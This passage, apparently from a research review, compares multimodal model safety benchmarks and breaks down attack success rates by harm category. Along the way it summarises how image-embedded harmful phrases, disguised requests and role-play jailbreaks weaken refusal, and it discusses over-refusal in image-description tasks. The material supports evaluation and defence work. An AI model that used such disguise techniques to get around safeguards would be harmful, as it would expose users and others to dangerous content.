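| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Pornography | 18.91 | 11.93 | 53.21 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Malware | 26.32 | 20.45 | 70.45 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Pornography | 24.33 | 13.76 | 46.79 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Malware | 32.14 | 11.36 | 68.18 |
| MiniGPT-4 | Pornography | 0.92 | 11.93 | 22.94 |
| MiniGPT-4 | Malware | 0.00 | 2.27 | 22.73 |

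MiniGPT-4 shows the opposite pattern, but it gave almost no harmful answers to text alone, so its ASR had little room to fall. In the run by Gou and colleagues, the photo lowered ASR for both malware and pornography in all five VLMs. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, malware ASR fell from 52.3% to 15.9%. The same kind of photo raised ASR for illegal activity in all five. Whether a picture makes a model more or less safe therefore depends on the type of harm as well as the type of picture.

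The drops most likely occur because the model doesn't recognise the request. Gou and colleagues show LLaVA-1.5 a generated photo for the phrase "hack into someone's bank account" and ask for the steps of the activity. The model explains how to work on a computer project, beginning with setting up a work space. The judge correctly counts this answer as safe, but the model has not refused. Software is hard to photograph, so this problem may affect the malware scenario more than others.

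The same problem affects comparisons between models. Liu, Zhu and colleagues measured refusal rates on a tenth of the benchmark and found no model that combined few harmful answers with many refusals. IDEFICS, for instance, stayed safe mostly by giving irrelevant answers, and MiniGPT-4 sometimes only described the picture. MiniGPT-4's order of categories with the combined picture is also unusual. Physical harm rises most, by 25.0 points, followed by malware and pornography, while illegal activity and fraud rise by only 17.5. This may partly reflect which phrases MiniGPT-4 could read.

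### How this compares with matching pictures

Only privacy has its own class in both studies. The fraud and illegal activity classes in *MM-SafetyBench* together cover roughly what Li, Guo and colleagues call financial crime. Its physical harm class overlaps with their violence class but also includes weapons development, warfare, critical infrastructure and self-harm. Their animal abuse class has no counterpart in *MM-SafetyBench*.

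The orders mostly agree on the harms that can be compared, even loosely. With matching pictures, MiniGPT-v2, Gemini Pro Vision and GPT-4V lost the most refusal on financial crime, then privacy, then violence. In the second run of *MM-SafetyBench*, illegal activity ranks above both privacy and physical harm in all five models, and privacy ranks above physical harm in all but mPLUG-Owl2.

LLaVA-1.5 is the model whose order changes. With matching pictures, it lost more refusal on privacy and violence than on financial crime. When the image carries the harmful part, it loses the most on illegal activity and fraud. Differences in the text baselines can explain much of this change. Given text alone, LLaVA-1.5 gave harmful answers to 40% of the financial-crime requests, but to only 5% of the illegal-activity questions and 9% of the fraud questions in *MM-SafetyBench*. *MM-SafetyBench* had screened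 its questions by having GPT-4 try to answer them, which probably left the more blatant ones. With a picture, the rates are much closer, at 77.3% for both financial crime and illegal activity and 66.9% for fraud.

Self-harm can't be compared because it has no separate score here. The 49-point rise for physical harm in LLaVA-1.5-7B doesn't show how much of the increase came from self-harm questions.

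Studies also disagree about whether the picture's content matters. In a pilot test, Liu, Zhu and colleagues paired each of 300 questions with a related picture and with a random, unrelated one. With the unrelated picture, LLaVA-1.5 gave harmful answers to only 5.1% of the illegal-activity questions and 2.3% of the hate questions, so that picture seems to have had little effect. But Li, Guo and colleagues found that even a blank canvas raised the model's average ASR by 28 points. The two studies used different questions and judges, and neither tested the other's pictures, so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

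### The order in newer models

Researchers still use the benchmark: *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026), a study of VLMs that can call tools, includes all 1,680 questions with their combined pictures. Fewer studies report scores for each scenario. *Risk Awareness Injection* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tests a defence, reports them for six. The next table compares its results for undefended models with the LLaVA-1.5 scores from 2023. All scores are ASR in percent with the combined picture.

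| Scenario | LLaVA-1.5-7B (2023) | DeepSeek-VL-7B (2024) | Qwen2-VL-7B (2024) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) | Qwen3-VL-8B (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 77.3 | 46.4 | 71.1 | 30.9 | 3.1 |
| Fraud | 66.9 | 40.9 | 74.3 | 50.0 | 4.6 |
| Malware | 70.5 | 29.6 | 84.1 | 75.0 | 9.1 |
| Physical harm | 62.5 | 43.8 | 69.4 | 61.8 | 13.2 |
| Pornography | 53.2 | 18.4 | 64.2 | 58.7 | 22.0 |
| Hate speech | 47.9 | 25.8 | 59.5 | 43.6 | 4.9 |

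Illegal activity has the highest ASR of the six scenarios in LLaVA-1.5 but the lowest in both Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL. Pornography has the second-lowest in LLaVA-1.5 and the highest in Qwen3-VL. Results from the three Qwen models suggest when the order changed. Between Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL, ASR fell by 40 points for illegal activity but by less than 10 for malware, physical harm and pornography. In Qwen3-VL, it fell by another 28 points for illegal activity, to almost zero, and by 37 to 66 points for the other five scenarios. Pornography fell the least of those five and still had the highest ASR, though with only 24 harmful answers out of 109.

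These scores don't show how much refusal the images took away, because Wang and colleagues report no text-only scores for comparison. If Qwen3-VL also gives harmful answers to a fifth of the pornography questions when they are plain text, the images could have removed almost none of its refusal on them. Wang and colleagues also describe using a safety system prompt with all models. This may include the undefended models, which would then do worse without it. Their judging method first counts any answer with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" as safe, which could lower the scores further.

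A revised version of the benchmark supports the finding about sexual content. *Evolving Contextual Safety in Multi-Modal Large Language Models via Inference-Time Self-Reflective Memory* (2026) introduces MM-SafetyBench++, which pairs each harmful request with a harmless one on the same theme. Qwen3-VL-8B refused 47.7% of the harmful requests about sexual content. In the other five scenarios, it refused between 79.9% (physical harm) and 96.9% (illegal activity). The scores are matched to scenarios here by question count. By both refusal rate and ASR, which are not interchangeable, the model is safest on illegal activity and least safe on sexual content.

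The test set's age is a reason for caution about the low scores. *MME-Safety* (2026), a newer benchmark, criticises the uneven quality of the test set's samples. Liu, Zhu and colleagues warned that their method might stop working on models trained with data derived from it. If Qwen's developers used such data, scores would have fallen most in the scenarios that the data covered best, and part of the new order would reflect the model's familiarity with these questions.

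## How much of the difference between categories comes from the way it is measured?

The rankings so far use percentage points of attack success rate (ASR), and part of their order depends on that choice. A category's ASR can't rise by many points if the backbone already gives harmful answers to most requests in that category. In LLaVA-1.5's matching-picture results, privacy and violence still rank highest on two other scales, but the order of the other three categories changes.

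| Category | Rise in points | Share of harmless answers lost | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 48.0 | 73.5% | 2.20 |
| Violence | 45.3 | 69.4% | 2.02 |
| Animal abuse | 36.7 | 44.4% | 1.72 |
| Self-harm | 34.7 | 39.4% | 1.86 |
| Financial crime | 31.3 | 58.0% | 1.39 |

The share of harmless answers lost is the drop in harmless answers divided by the number the backbone gave. On privacy, Vicuna gave 98 harmless answers and LLaVA-1.5 gave 26, a loss of 72 out of 98. Financial crime moves from last to third by this measure because Vicuna gave only 81 harmless answers there, and LLaVA-1.5 gave 47 fewer.

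Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which here are the number of harmful answers divided by the number of harmless ones. On privacy, Vicuna gave 52 harmful answers and 98 harmless ones, so its odds were 0.53 and its log-odds were −0.63. LLaVA-1.5 gave 124 harmful answers and 26 harmless ones, so its odds were 4.77 and its log-odds were 1.56. The difference in log-odds is 2.20. An ASR of 20% has log-odds of −1.39, 50% has 0 and 80% has 1.39.

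On the log-odds scale, a change of 10 percentage points is larger near 0% or 100% than near 50%. A rise in compliance from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the log-odds, while a rise from 1% to 11% adds 2.50. That seems reasonable for refusal, because a model that almost never complies has to change a great deal before it complies with one request in nine.

### Could a picture weaken refusal equally for every harm?

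Suppose adding a picture raises the log-odds of a harmful answer by the same amount in every category. The rate of harmful answers would still rise by more percentage points in some categories than in others, because they start at different rates. If the log-odds rise by 1.82, which multiplies the odds by about six, a category that starts at 1% rises by 5 points, one at 29% by 43 points and one at 90% by 8. A researcher who looked only at percentage points would conclude that the picture affects some categories far more than others.

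The log-odds rise in LLaVA-1.5 averages 1.82, with more weight on the more precisely measured harms. Gemini Pro Vision happens to have the same average. The next table compares the rises Li and colleagues measured with those that a log-odds shift of 1.82 for every harm would produce from the same backbone scores, all in percentage points.

| Category | LLaVA-1.5, measured | LLaVA-1.5, equal shift | Gemini Pro Vision, measured | Gemini Pro Vision, equal shift |
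|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial crime | 31.3 | 38.0 | 38.2 | 35.9 |
| Privacy | 48.0 | 41.9 | 33.3 | 33.8 |
| Violence | 45.3 | 41.9 | 21.3 | 28.3 |
| Animal abuse | 36.7 | 39.1 | 17.6 | 7.9 |
| Self-harm | 34.7 | 33.7 | 5.5 | 5.8 |

For Gemini Pro Vision, financial crime rose seven times as much as self-harm in percentage points, and an equal shift would produce nearly the same gap. The difference would then come from Gemini Pro's starting levels (13.8% for financial crime and 1.2% for self-harm), not from the picture affecting one harm more than the other. But the self-harm baseline is based on one or two harmful answers, so some of this agreement could be luck.

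For LLaVA-1.5, an equal shift in log-odds accounts for about half of the spread between the highest and lowest harms. With that shift, financial crime would have come fourth, about 4 points above self-harm, so Vicuna's high starting level explains only part of why financial crime came last. Still, the data don't rule out an equal shift. A chi-squared test suggests that if the true shift were the same for all five harms, chance alone would make the log-odds rises at least this uneven about a quarter of the time. Zhang and colleagues also found that a blank picture tends to move refusal of harmless and harmful requests in the same direction, which is some indirect support for an equal shift.

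The argument fails when the image contains the harmful phrase. When Gou and colleagues ran MM-SafetyBench, LLaVA-1.5-7B went from 14.3% to 66.9% on fraud and from 52.3% to 61.4% on malware. In log-odds, these rises are 2.49 and 0.37, which differ by about four standard errors. Different starting levels can't explain that gap, though some of it may come from pictures that the model couldn't interpret, as discussed below.

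The right scale depends on the purpose. Points show how many more harmful answers users would get. Log-odds are better for comparing how much vision weakens refusal across different harms, provided that the backbone's score isn't zero.

### What a score of zero hides

Llama-2-Chat, the backbone of MiniGPT-v2 and MiniGPT-4, gave no harmful answers in four of the five categories. The rise in log-odds can't be calculated for those four, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. A common correction, which Zhang and colleagues use, adds half an answer to each count. But this gives all four categories the same starting value, so ranking them by their rise produces the same order as ranking them by the VLM's final scores.

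A model that gives a harmful answer once in 250 requests and one that does so once in 1,000 will both usually score zero on a test of 150, although the second has a much larger safety margin. MiniGPT-v2 gave harmful answers to 60.7% of financial crime requests and 27.3% of self-harm requests. If the true rates for its backbone, Llama-2-Chat, were 0.4% and 0.1%, then the log-odds of a harmful answer rose by about 5.9 in both categories, and the whole 33-point gap came from a difference in the backbone that the test was too small to detect.

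These true rates are invented, and others would fit just as well. We therefore can't tell from the two MiniGPT models whether the picture weakened refusal more for financial crime or whether refusal there was already closer to failing. We could tell from a larger test, or from a harder one with requests that sometimes get past Llama-2-Chat as plain text.

Log-odds are also infinite at 100%, which LLaVA-1.5-7B reached on financial advice in MM-SafetyBench with the combined picture.

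### How much could be chance?

A different set of questions about the same harm would give a somewhat different score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the usual formula for the standard error of a rate p on n questions, √(p(1 − p)/n). The 95% margin is 1.96 times that. At a rate of 50%, the margin is 8 points for 150 requests and 15 points for the 44 malware questions in MM-SafetyBench. Liu and colleagues measured refusal rates on a smaller version with only five malware questions, which gives a margin of 44 points.

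The usual formula for the margin of error is unreliable when the rate is near zero. GPT-4V gave no harmful answers to 150 self-harm requests, and the formula would give that result a margin of exactly zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which here runs from 0% to 2.5%. For rates not close to 0% or 100%, the usual formula is only slightly off at these sample sizes. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time.

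A loss is the difference between two scores, so it has two sources of error. For LLaVA-1.5 on privacy, treating the two scores as independent gives a margin of 9.7 points. But Vicuna and LLaVA-1.5 answered the same requests, and comparing them request by request takes account of this:

**SE(loss)² = SE(VLM)² + SE(backbone)² − 2 × r × SE(VLM) × SE(backbone)**

Here SE is the standard error and r is the correlation between the two models' results on individual requests. If both models tend to fail on the same requests, r is positive and the margin shrinks. Given the totals for privacy, the margin could be anywhere from 8.0 points, if LLaVA-1.5 failed on every request that Vicuna failed on, to 12.4 points, if their failures overlapped as little as possible. Miller expects positive correlations even between unrelated models, so the true margin is probably somewhat under 9.7 points.

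Pairing helps less with the ranking of harms. Privacy and financial crime consist of different requests, so the errors in their losses still add up. The gap between them in LLaVA-1.5 is 16.7 points, and the margin of error is about 14 points without pairing and at least 11 with it. These two harms also have the largest and smallest losses of the five, and picking the extremes after seeing the results tends to exaggerate a gap. The 3.3-point gap between self-harm and financial crime is well within the margin of error under any assumption.

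These margins ignore the grouping of Li and colleagues' requests by keyword. Accounting for it could widen them by a factor of up to 1.7. In Miller's examples from real tests, accounting for such groups increased the standard error by 10% to 205%. Sampling several answers to each request would narrow the margins. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends combining this with pairing, since a model may answer the same question differently from one run to the next.

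### Judges that are wrong about particular harms

Judges make mistakes more often on some harms than on others, which can favour some harms in the ranking. A uniform error rate would only blur it. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight automatic judges to the same 1,040 answers from two text-only models under attack. One of the researchers also labelled the answers by hand and found 4.2% harmful for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3. The judges' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%.

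Many of the mistakes were concentrated in particular categories of harm. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 Llama-3 answers that the researcher had labelled harmful, and 14 of those 16 were responses to requests for misinformation, such as fake news. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 34 answers that the researcher considered harmless. Almost all were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons, and the tool seems to have reacted to the mention of a bomb. A ranking of categories based on the HarmBench classifier would therefore put misinformation too low, and one based on OpenAI's tool would put weapons too high.

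Subtracting the backbone's score does not cancel the judge's errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) corrects an attack success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of its "harmful" verdicts that are right. If precision is 90% for one harm and 60% for another, a measured rise of 40 points in each becomes 36 and 24 points after correction.

Automatic judges can be badly wrong when a model is under attack. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people reviewed 6,642 answers that an automatic judge had called harmful and agreed with the judge on only 1,437. Four other judges did little better than chance on average, and their accuracy varied by type of harm. However, some of these attacks try thousands of versions of a request, which gives a judge many chances to wrongly call an answer harmful. Ordinary requests with one picture should cause fewer errors.

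Li and colleagues chose Beaver-dam-7B because its training data covered all five of their harms. The model is therefore unlikely to miss any of them entirely, but it may be more accurate on some than on others. Liu and colleagues had three engineers check GPT-4's verdicts and found them comparable to human review, but they didn't report accuracy for each scenario.

Judges that check only for refusals avoid some of these disputes. Zhang and colleagues had two models sort about 86,000 answers into refused and answered, and the two agreed on 95.3%. But these judges don't measure whether an answer is harmful. Wan and colleagues describe a model that answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates. A refusal judge would count this as a successful attack, while two of the harm judges treated it as parody. Wan and colleagues' own guideline also varies by type of harm. It counts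 weapon instructions as harmful even if they wouldn't work, but counts fake news only if it could plausibly mislead someone. Switching from a refusal judge to a harm judge would therefore lower the score for misinformation more than the score for weapons.

### Answers that are safe because the model missed the point

If a model gives harmless answers whenever it fails to understand the image, its ASR in the request-in-image condition is the product of two rates:

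**ASR = share of images understood × ASR on the images understood**

Suppose a VLM correctly interprets 90% of the fraud images and 60% of the malware images, and gives harmful answers to three quarters of the requests it interprets correctly in each category. Its overall rate of harmful answers would be 67.5% for fraud and 45% for malware, even though it is equally likely to refuse a correctly interpreted request in either category. The model would also appear to become less safe if its developers improved its ability to read images.

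Liu and colleagues found another kind of accidental safety in CogVLM, whose answers had too little detail to be useful. In a separate test with typed key phrases, Li and colleagues reduced the reading problem by prompting open models up to five times, until the model wrote out the phrase. This precaution is unnecessary for the matching-picture results because the text contains the whole request.

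### When the text gives the harm away

A complete text request also has a drawback, because a model can refuse it without looking at the picture. In *VLSBench*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) call this visual leakage and report finding it in several popular benchmarks. They had a safety classifier, Llama Guard 3 Vision, judge each request with and without its picture. In four benchmarks, it judged less than 1% of requests unsafe with the picture but safe without it. With GPT-4o as the classifier, the figure was at most 5%.

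On such benchmarks, text training alone appears to be enough to make a VLM safe. Hu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 2,000 harmful text questions with safe answers and 1,000 ordinary questions. The share of safe answers on VLSafe, one of the four benchmarks, rose from 25.3% to 99.6%. Training on pictures and text together raised it to about 96%.

They then built VLSBench, a set of 2,241 image-text pairs in which the text sounds harmless and the danger comes from combining it with the picture. In one pair, a picture of drugs and syringes accompanies a question about how much to use for fast results. The table gives the percentage of safe answers.

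| Model | No added safety training | Text training | Training with pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 6.6 | 14.0 | 21.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 8.7 | 14.7 | 28.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 13.8 | 67.4 | 78.4 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that text training works less well than training with images once the leak is closed. That is true in all three models, but in Qwen2-VL text training still achieved more than 80% of the gain from training with images. The two kinds of training also used different datasets. In a cleaner comparison, LLaVA-1.5-7B was trained on the same examples with and without their pictures, using a method that teaches a model to prefer one answer over another. It gave safe answers to 27.0% of VLSBench after training with the pictures and 14.0% after training without them.

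MM-SafetyBench falls between the two extremes. On its combined pictures, text training raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate of safe answers from 20.1% to 52.9%, and training with pictures raised it to 90.9%. Hu and colleagues suggest that text training did worse here because many of the questions use phrases like "the image shows", which never occur in text-only training data.

Leakage could distort a ranking of harms if the wording reveals some harms more clearly than others. A request that names suicide is easy to refuse from the text alone, while a request to copy a document may look dangerous only beside a picture of a passport. The matching-picture results measure whether a model still acts on a harmful text when a picture is present, not whether it recognises danger in the picture itself. The ranking could be different in a test of that recognition.

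VLSBench can't supply that second order in usable form. It sorts its pairs into six categories (violence, illegal activity, self-harm, sexual content, hate and privacy), but Hu and colleagues chart the results by category without printing the figures. A refusal loss would also be hard to define, since a backbone that receives only the harmless text has nothing to refuse. The nearest substitute is a test on 200 pairs in which a language model read a description of the picture. Qwen2.5-7B gave safe answers to 22.0%, compared with 16.0% for Qwen2-VL-7B with the actual pictures. Qwen2.5 is newer than Qwen2-VL's backbone, and the gap is within the margin of error. But the text model still failed on 78% of the pairs, which suggests that most failures on VLSBench are not refusals lost to vision.

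Some judges also fail when the text looks harmless. Of 100 unsafe answers from VLSBench, the text-only version of Llama Guard 3 identified none as unsafe, while GPT-4o, which was also given the picture, identified 84. The benchmark also shows unusually clearly that a safe answer need not be a refusal. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave safe answers to 49.8% of the pairs but refused only 1.3%, because nearly all its safe answers were warnings.

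### Category borders and harder questions

In VLSBench, physical self-injury makes up only a third of the "self-harm" pairs. Another third covers risky behaviour such as reckless driving or extreme sports without safety gear, and most of the rest concerns drugs and poisoning. A model could refuse every question about self-injury and still do badly on this category by giving advice on dangerous stunts.

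Harm categories can also differ in whether the picture or the text carries the risk. *USB* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorted the contents of existing benchmarks by 61 kinds of harm and by whether the picture, the text, both or neither looked risky on its own. Only 59.8% of the 244 combinations had more than 20 examples. If most privacy requests in a collection have risky text and most violence requests have risky pictures, comparing the two harms partly compares risky text with risky pictures.

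Benchmarks vary even more in difficulty. Averaged over the same ten VLMs, ASR was 7.5% on one benchmark, 17.7% on MM-SafetyBench and 44.0% on VLSBench, and Zheng and colleagues report that one model's score typically differs by more than 40 points between benchmarks. Their own benchmark averages 53.3%, partly because they kept only requests that had drawn a harmful answer from at least one of ten models. Such a filter can also affect some categories more than others. If almost every blunt request about hate fails against all ten models, mostly subtle ones will remain, and the models will look weaker on hate than they are.

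Comparing a VLM's score with its backbone's partly corrects for differences in question wording. If subtle wording raises the log-odds of a harmful answer by the same amount in both models, subtracting one model's log-odds from the other's removes the effect, but a difference in points generally still includes it. When a study reports only the VLM's score with a picture, as Wang and colleagues do for Qwen3-VL, readers can't distinguish a harm with harder questions from one on which the model refuses less.

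## Which harms do the multimodal models of 2025 and 2026 refuse least?

Recent tests differ on which harm models refuse least. In two tests of models that can also make images, the models did worst or nearly worst on illegal activity. But in the MM-SafetyBench scores that Wang and colleagues reported, Qwen3-VL-8B was safest on illegal activity. Models refuse self-harm content most often when they have to describe pictures of harmful text, but one image-making model did worst on self-harm.

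These per-category findings show how a model scores on each harm in one condition, not how much that score differs from the score for the same requests as text. The studies make some comparisons with text, but they report the change only for all harms together. The newest closed models they test are GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5, all from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones.

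### Models that answer questions and make images

Unlike a VLM, a unified multimodal model can return pictures as well as text, which gives it a second way to cause harm.

In *UniSAFE*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested 15 of these models, or closely related ones, on 6,802 requests. They started with a harmful result, such as a phishing email or a picture of a knife attack, and wrote several requests that would lead to it. For harmful text, the model received a written instruction, the same instruction printed on a white picture, or an innocent-looking question with a picture that revealed its harmful meaning. For harmful pictures, it was asked to draw from a description, edit a picture, combine two pictures, or make a series of edits over four turns.

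On average, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and OmniGen2 did well on sexual and disturbing content. They did worst on illicit and dangerous content in both text and image outputs, and on one subcategory of violence in image outputs. "Illicit and dangerous" covers depictions of illegal or dangerous acts and instructions for them. Scams, hacking and privacy are separate classes in the text results. Self-harm isn't a top-level class for either text or images, so this ranking can't show whether it is still the best protected.

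The requests are disguised. To get a phishing email, for example, the user asks the model to expand a short summary into a full draft for a security training module. A model could refuse every blunt request for a phishing email and still write this one. Models may therefore score low on illicit content because such requests are easy to disguise, rather than because the models would comply with blunt ones.

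Some of the protection also comes from outside the model. When GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 declined to make an image, the refusal always came from the surrounding system. For text, most of GPT-5's refusals came from the model itself, while most of Gemini's still came from the system. Good results on sexual images could therefore reflect a filter built to block such images. Lee, Cho and colleagues found no working refusals in the open models, including OmniGen2, so any differences between harms in OmniGen2 must have a cause other than refusal.

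The attack success rate varies more across harm categories when models produce text than when they produce images. Its standard deviation across categories was 33% to 37% of the average in the three text tasks, but only 9% to 19% in the four image tasks, so a ranking of harms is less distinct for image output.

*Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives exact figures for Bagel, an open unified model. Its benchmark, Uni-SafeBench, has 2,939 harmful requests across seven tasks. In one task, the model gets a harmless picture and an unrelated harmful question. In another, it is asked to draw a picture from a harmful description. The table shows the share of safe results for nine of the benchmark's kinds of harm.

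| Kind of harm | Questions | Safe answers (%) | Safe images, from 30 requests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activities | 60 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| Violation of public order | 60 | 15.0 | 53.3 |
| Sexual content | 15 | 20.0 | 46.7 |
| Personal identity documents | 19 | 31.6 | 90.0 |
| Blood and violence | 60 | 46.7 | 73.3 |
| Insults and hatred | 20 | 55.0 | 56.7 |
| Self-harm | 21 | 57.1 | 20.0 |
| Dangerous behaviour | 40 | 65.0 | 40.0 |
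| Privacy of public figures | 20 | 80.0 | 90.0 |

Bagel gave safe answers to only 4 of the 60 questions about illegal activities, the lowest share of any harm. Peng and colleagues call this 6.7% a refusal rate, but they also count harmless answers that aren't refusals, so the true refusal rate may be even lower. Bagel gave safe answers to 12 of the 21 self-harm questions, with a 95% interval of about 37% to 76%. That is clearly better than its result for illegal activities, but self-harm's exact rank among the harms is uncertain.

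The order changes almost completely when Bagel makes images. Self-harm drops to last place, with 6 safe images out of 30, while illegal activities move to the middle. Across the 13 kinds of harm in both tasks, the rank correlation between the two orders is about 0.2, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

Bagel did not explicitly refuse any image request, so the image column doesn't measure refusal. Peng and colleagues explain that open unified models generate images through a separate process that makes refusing structurally difficult. An image therefore counts as safe when the harmful element doesn't appear in it. They suggest that Bagel may score as safe on identity documents and public figures because it can't draw recognisable ones. A wounded arm is also easier to draw than tax fraud, so abstract harms in general probably score as safer in image generation.

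Bagel is also an unusually poor basis for generalising about other models. On the same set of harmful questions with harmless pictures, 38.5% of its answers were safe overall, compared with 95.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 97.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image.

### What models refuse to describe

Protection against self-harm looks much stronger in *DUAL-Bench*, which measures something close to excess caution. It tests 18 VLMs on pictures with harmful instructions printed as text, using 100 pictures for each of 12 harms. The request is always "Describe the image." Describing a picture is a legitimate task, so a flat refusal counts as a fault. Each picture also has a harmless version. For example, "Tell me the best ways to end my life" becomes a request for ways to mend it.

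Nearly all model families refused most often when requests involved suicide and self-harm or child sexual exploitation. Mass-casualty weapons, violent crimes and sex-related crimes also drew more refusals than average, though fewer than those two categories. Privacy and intellectual property drew few, even from the GPT-4.1 and Llama models, which refused often in every other category.

The reported refusal rates for the GPT-5 family are 25% for self-harm, 7% for child sexual exploitation and nearly zero for privacy. These rates are probably for GPT-5 itself, not an average across the family's three sizes. GPT-5 declined to describe 2.8% of the 1,200 harmful pictures, or about 34, and self-harm and child sexual exploitation would account for 32 of them. If so, GPT-5 described almost all the other pictures.

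The benchmark's refusal rate includes "safe completions", in which the model describes the picture and warns about its content instead of declining to answer. About four fifths of GPT-5's refusals were of this kind. GPT-4.1 held back on 70.4% of the harmful pictures and gave a safe completion for only 0.2%. When the picture contained a question about hiding self-injury, the GPT-5 models most often described it with a warning, while GPT-4.1 and the Llama models refused outright. Both responses show that the model detected the self-harm.

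The benchmark doesn't directly test whether the same models would refuse a user who asked for help with self-harm, though some models seem to have treated the printed text as the user's request. Even with a harmless picture, GPT-4.1 tried to follow the printed instruction instead of describing it. For models that make this mistake, the task resembles the request-in-image condition, so their refusals are some evidence of how they treat harmful requests.

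The examples also differ in severity. One of the privacy requests asks for "the shopping cart details of my customer", which a shop owner could ask innocently. The request about ending one's life is far more alarming. Part of the gap between privacy and self-harm may therefore come from the severity of the requests. The gap also doesn't measure refusal lost relative to text, because the researchers did not test the harmful instructions as plain text.

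### Recognising danger is a different skill

When the danger appears only in a picture or a sound, a model's failure to recognise it can be mistaken for lost refusal. *MCBench* (Luong, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tests recognition on its own, using 1,196 scenes that each combine an image, an audio clip and a spoken line given as text. The scenes come in pairs, one safe and one unsafe, that differ in only one or two details. The model has to say whether a scene is safe or unsafe, so guessing would score 50%.

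The table gives the share of correct judgements for Gemini 2.5 Flash, along with the average across all eight models in the main results.

| Harm | Gemini, unsafe scenes | Gemini, safe scenes | Average, unsafe scenes | Average, safe scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 80.6 | 78.6 | 66.3 | 76.8 |
| Property damage | 84.6 | 59.3 | 65.2 | 65.6 |
| Illegal harm | 73.3 | 32.6 | 61.3 | 43.5 |
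| Social harm | 44.0 | 62.6 | 46.4 | 57.2 |

Luong and colleagues conclude that models do worse on social and illegal harm than on physical harm and property damage. Gemini's errors differed between the two weak categories. It recognised nearly three quarters of the unsafe scenes involving crime but also flagged two thirds of the safe ones as unsafe, so an assistant with that tendency would refuse too much. On social harm, which covers exclusion, exploitation and misuse of information, Gemini missed more than half of the unsafe scenes, which in an assistant would mean going along with harmful requests.

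This benchmark gives some reason to expect models to have trouble with harms that leave few visible traces, which might include parts of what other benchmarks call privacy and hate. It doesn't suggest that models will comply more readily with illegal requests.

The models seem able to recognise what makes a scene dangerous but often fail to pick it out. When a written list of the relevant conditions replaced the scene, Gemini recognised 99.8% of the unsafe cases, up from 70.7%, but its accuracy on safe cases fell by almost 17 points. In one safe driving scene, models treated a phone notification as proof that the driver was using the phone. With the original scenes, Gemini's reasoning mentioned only 37% of the relevant conditions for social harm, compared with 46% for property damage. An AI judge made those counts, and its agreement with human annotators was moderate (Cohen's kappa of 0.52,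 where 1 is perfect), so the difference between categories is approximate.

### Do pictures still make models less safe?

Pictures have little average effect on refusal in several recent commercial models, and in some they increase it. If pictures no longer weakened refusal, it would matter much less which kinds of harmful request lose the most refusal.

In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) compared two generations of four model families. Professional red-teamers, people hired to provoke harmful answers, wrote 363 prompts with pictures and a matching text-only version of each. Most of the picture prompts combined a harmless image with harmful text, while others put the harmful text inside the image or paired a harmful image with neutral text. Human annotators rated the answers. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) in percent.

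| Model | Text only | With picture | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 9 | −21 |
| GPT-5 | 26 | 27 | +1 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 12 | 5 | −7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 19 | −1 |
| Pixtral 12B | 63 | 61 | −2 |
| Pixtral Large | 60 | 50 | −10 |
| Qwen VL Plus | 31 | 47 | +16 |
| Qwen Omni | 33 | 35 | +2 |

With this many prompts, a difference of less than about 6 points could easily be due to chance. So GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Pixtral Large were clearly less safe with text than with pictures, Qwen VL Plus was clearly less safe with pictures, and the other four models were about equally safe with both. The paper's text gives different figures for some of the older models, but its statistical model matches the table. These comparisons use each VLM's own text score, not its backbone's score.

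The prompts were jailbreaks that used role play, distracting noise or instructions not to refuse. These tricks already weaken refusal in text, so there is less refusal left for a picture to remove. The results for plain requests could differ.

Ford and colleagues aimed 334 of the prompts at illegal activity, 256 at unethical behaviour and 136 at disinformation. Their table reports success rates by model and type of prompt, not by harm, so it does not help rank the harms. The study has no separate categories for self-harm or sexual content.

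Lee, Cho and colleagues found a similar pattern with disguised requests. None of the 13 models they tested on text output had a higher ASR when the instruction was printed on a picture than when it was typed. With a revealing picture and an innocent question, only GPT-5 became less safe than on text, as its ASR rose from 6.2% to 12.7%. The three judges' estimates of the second figure ranged from 5.1% to 23.5%, but each was about twice that judge's text figure or more. Gemini 2.5's ASR was nearly the same in both cases, at 36.4% on text and 36.0% with the revealing picture.

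Show-o, a small unified model, is another case of accidental safety. Its ASR was 15.5% on typed instructions and 0.0% on printed ones, but it answered the printed ones harmlessly instead of refusing them, most likely because it couldn't read the text. Its average score on them was exactly 1.00, on a judges' scale where 0 is a refusal and 1 is a harmless answer. Its successor, Show-o2, had an ASR of 54.1% on typed instructions and 13.2% on printed ones.

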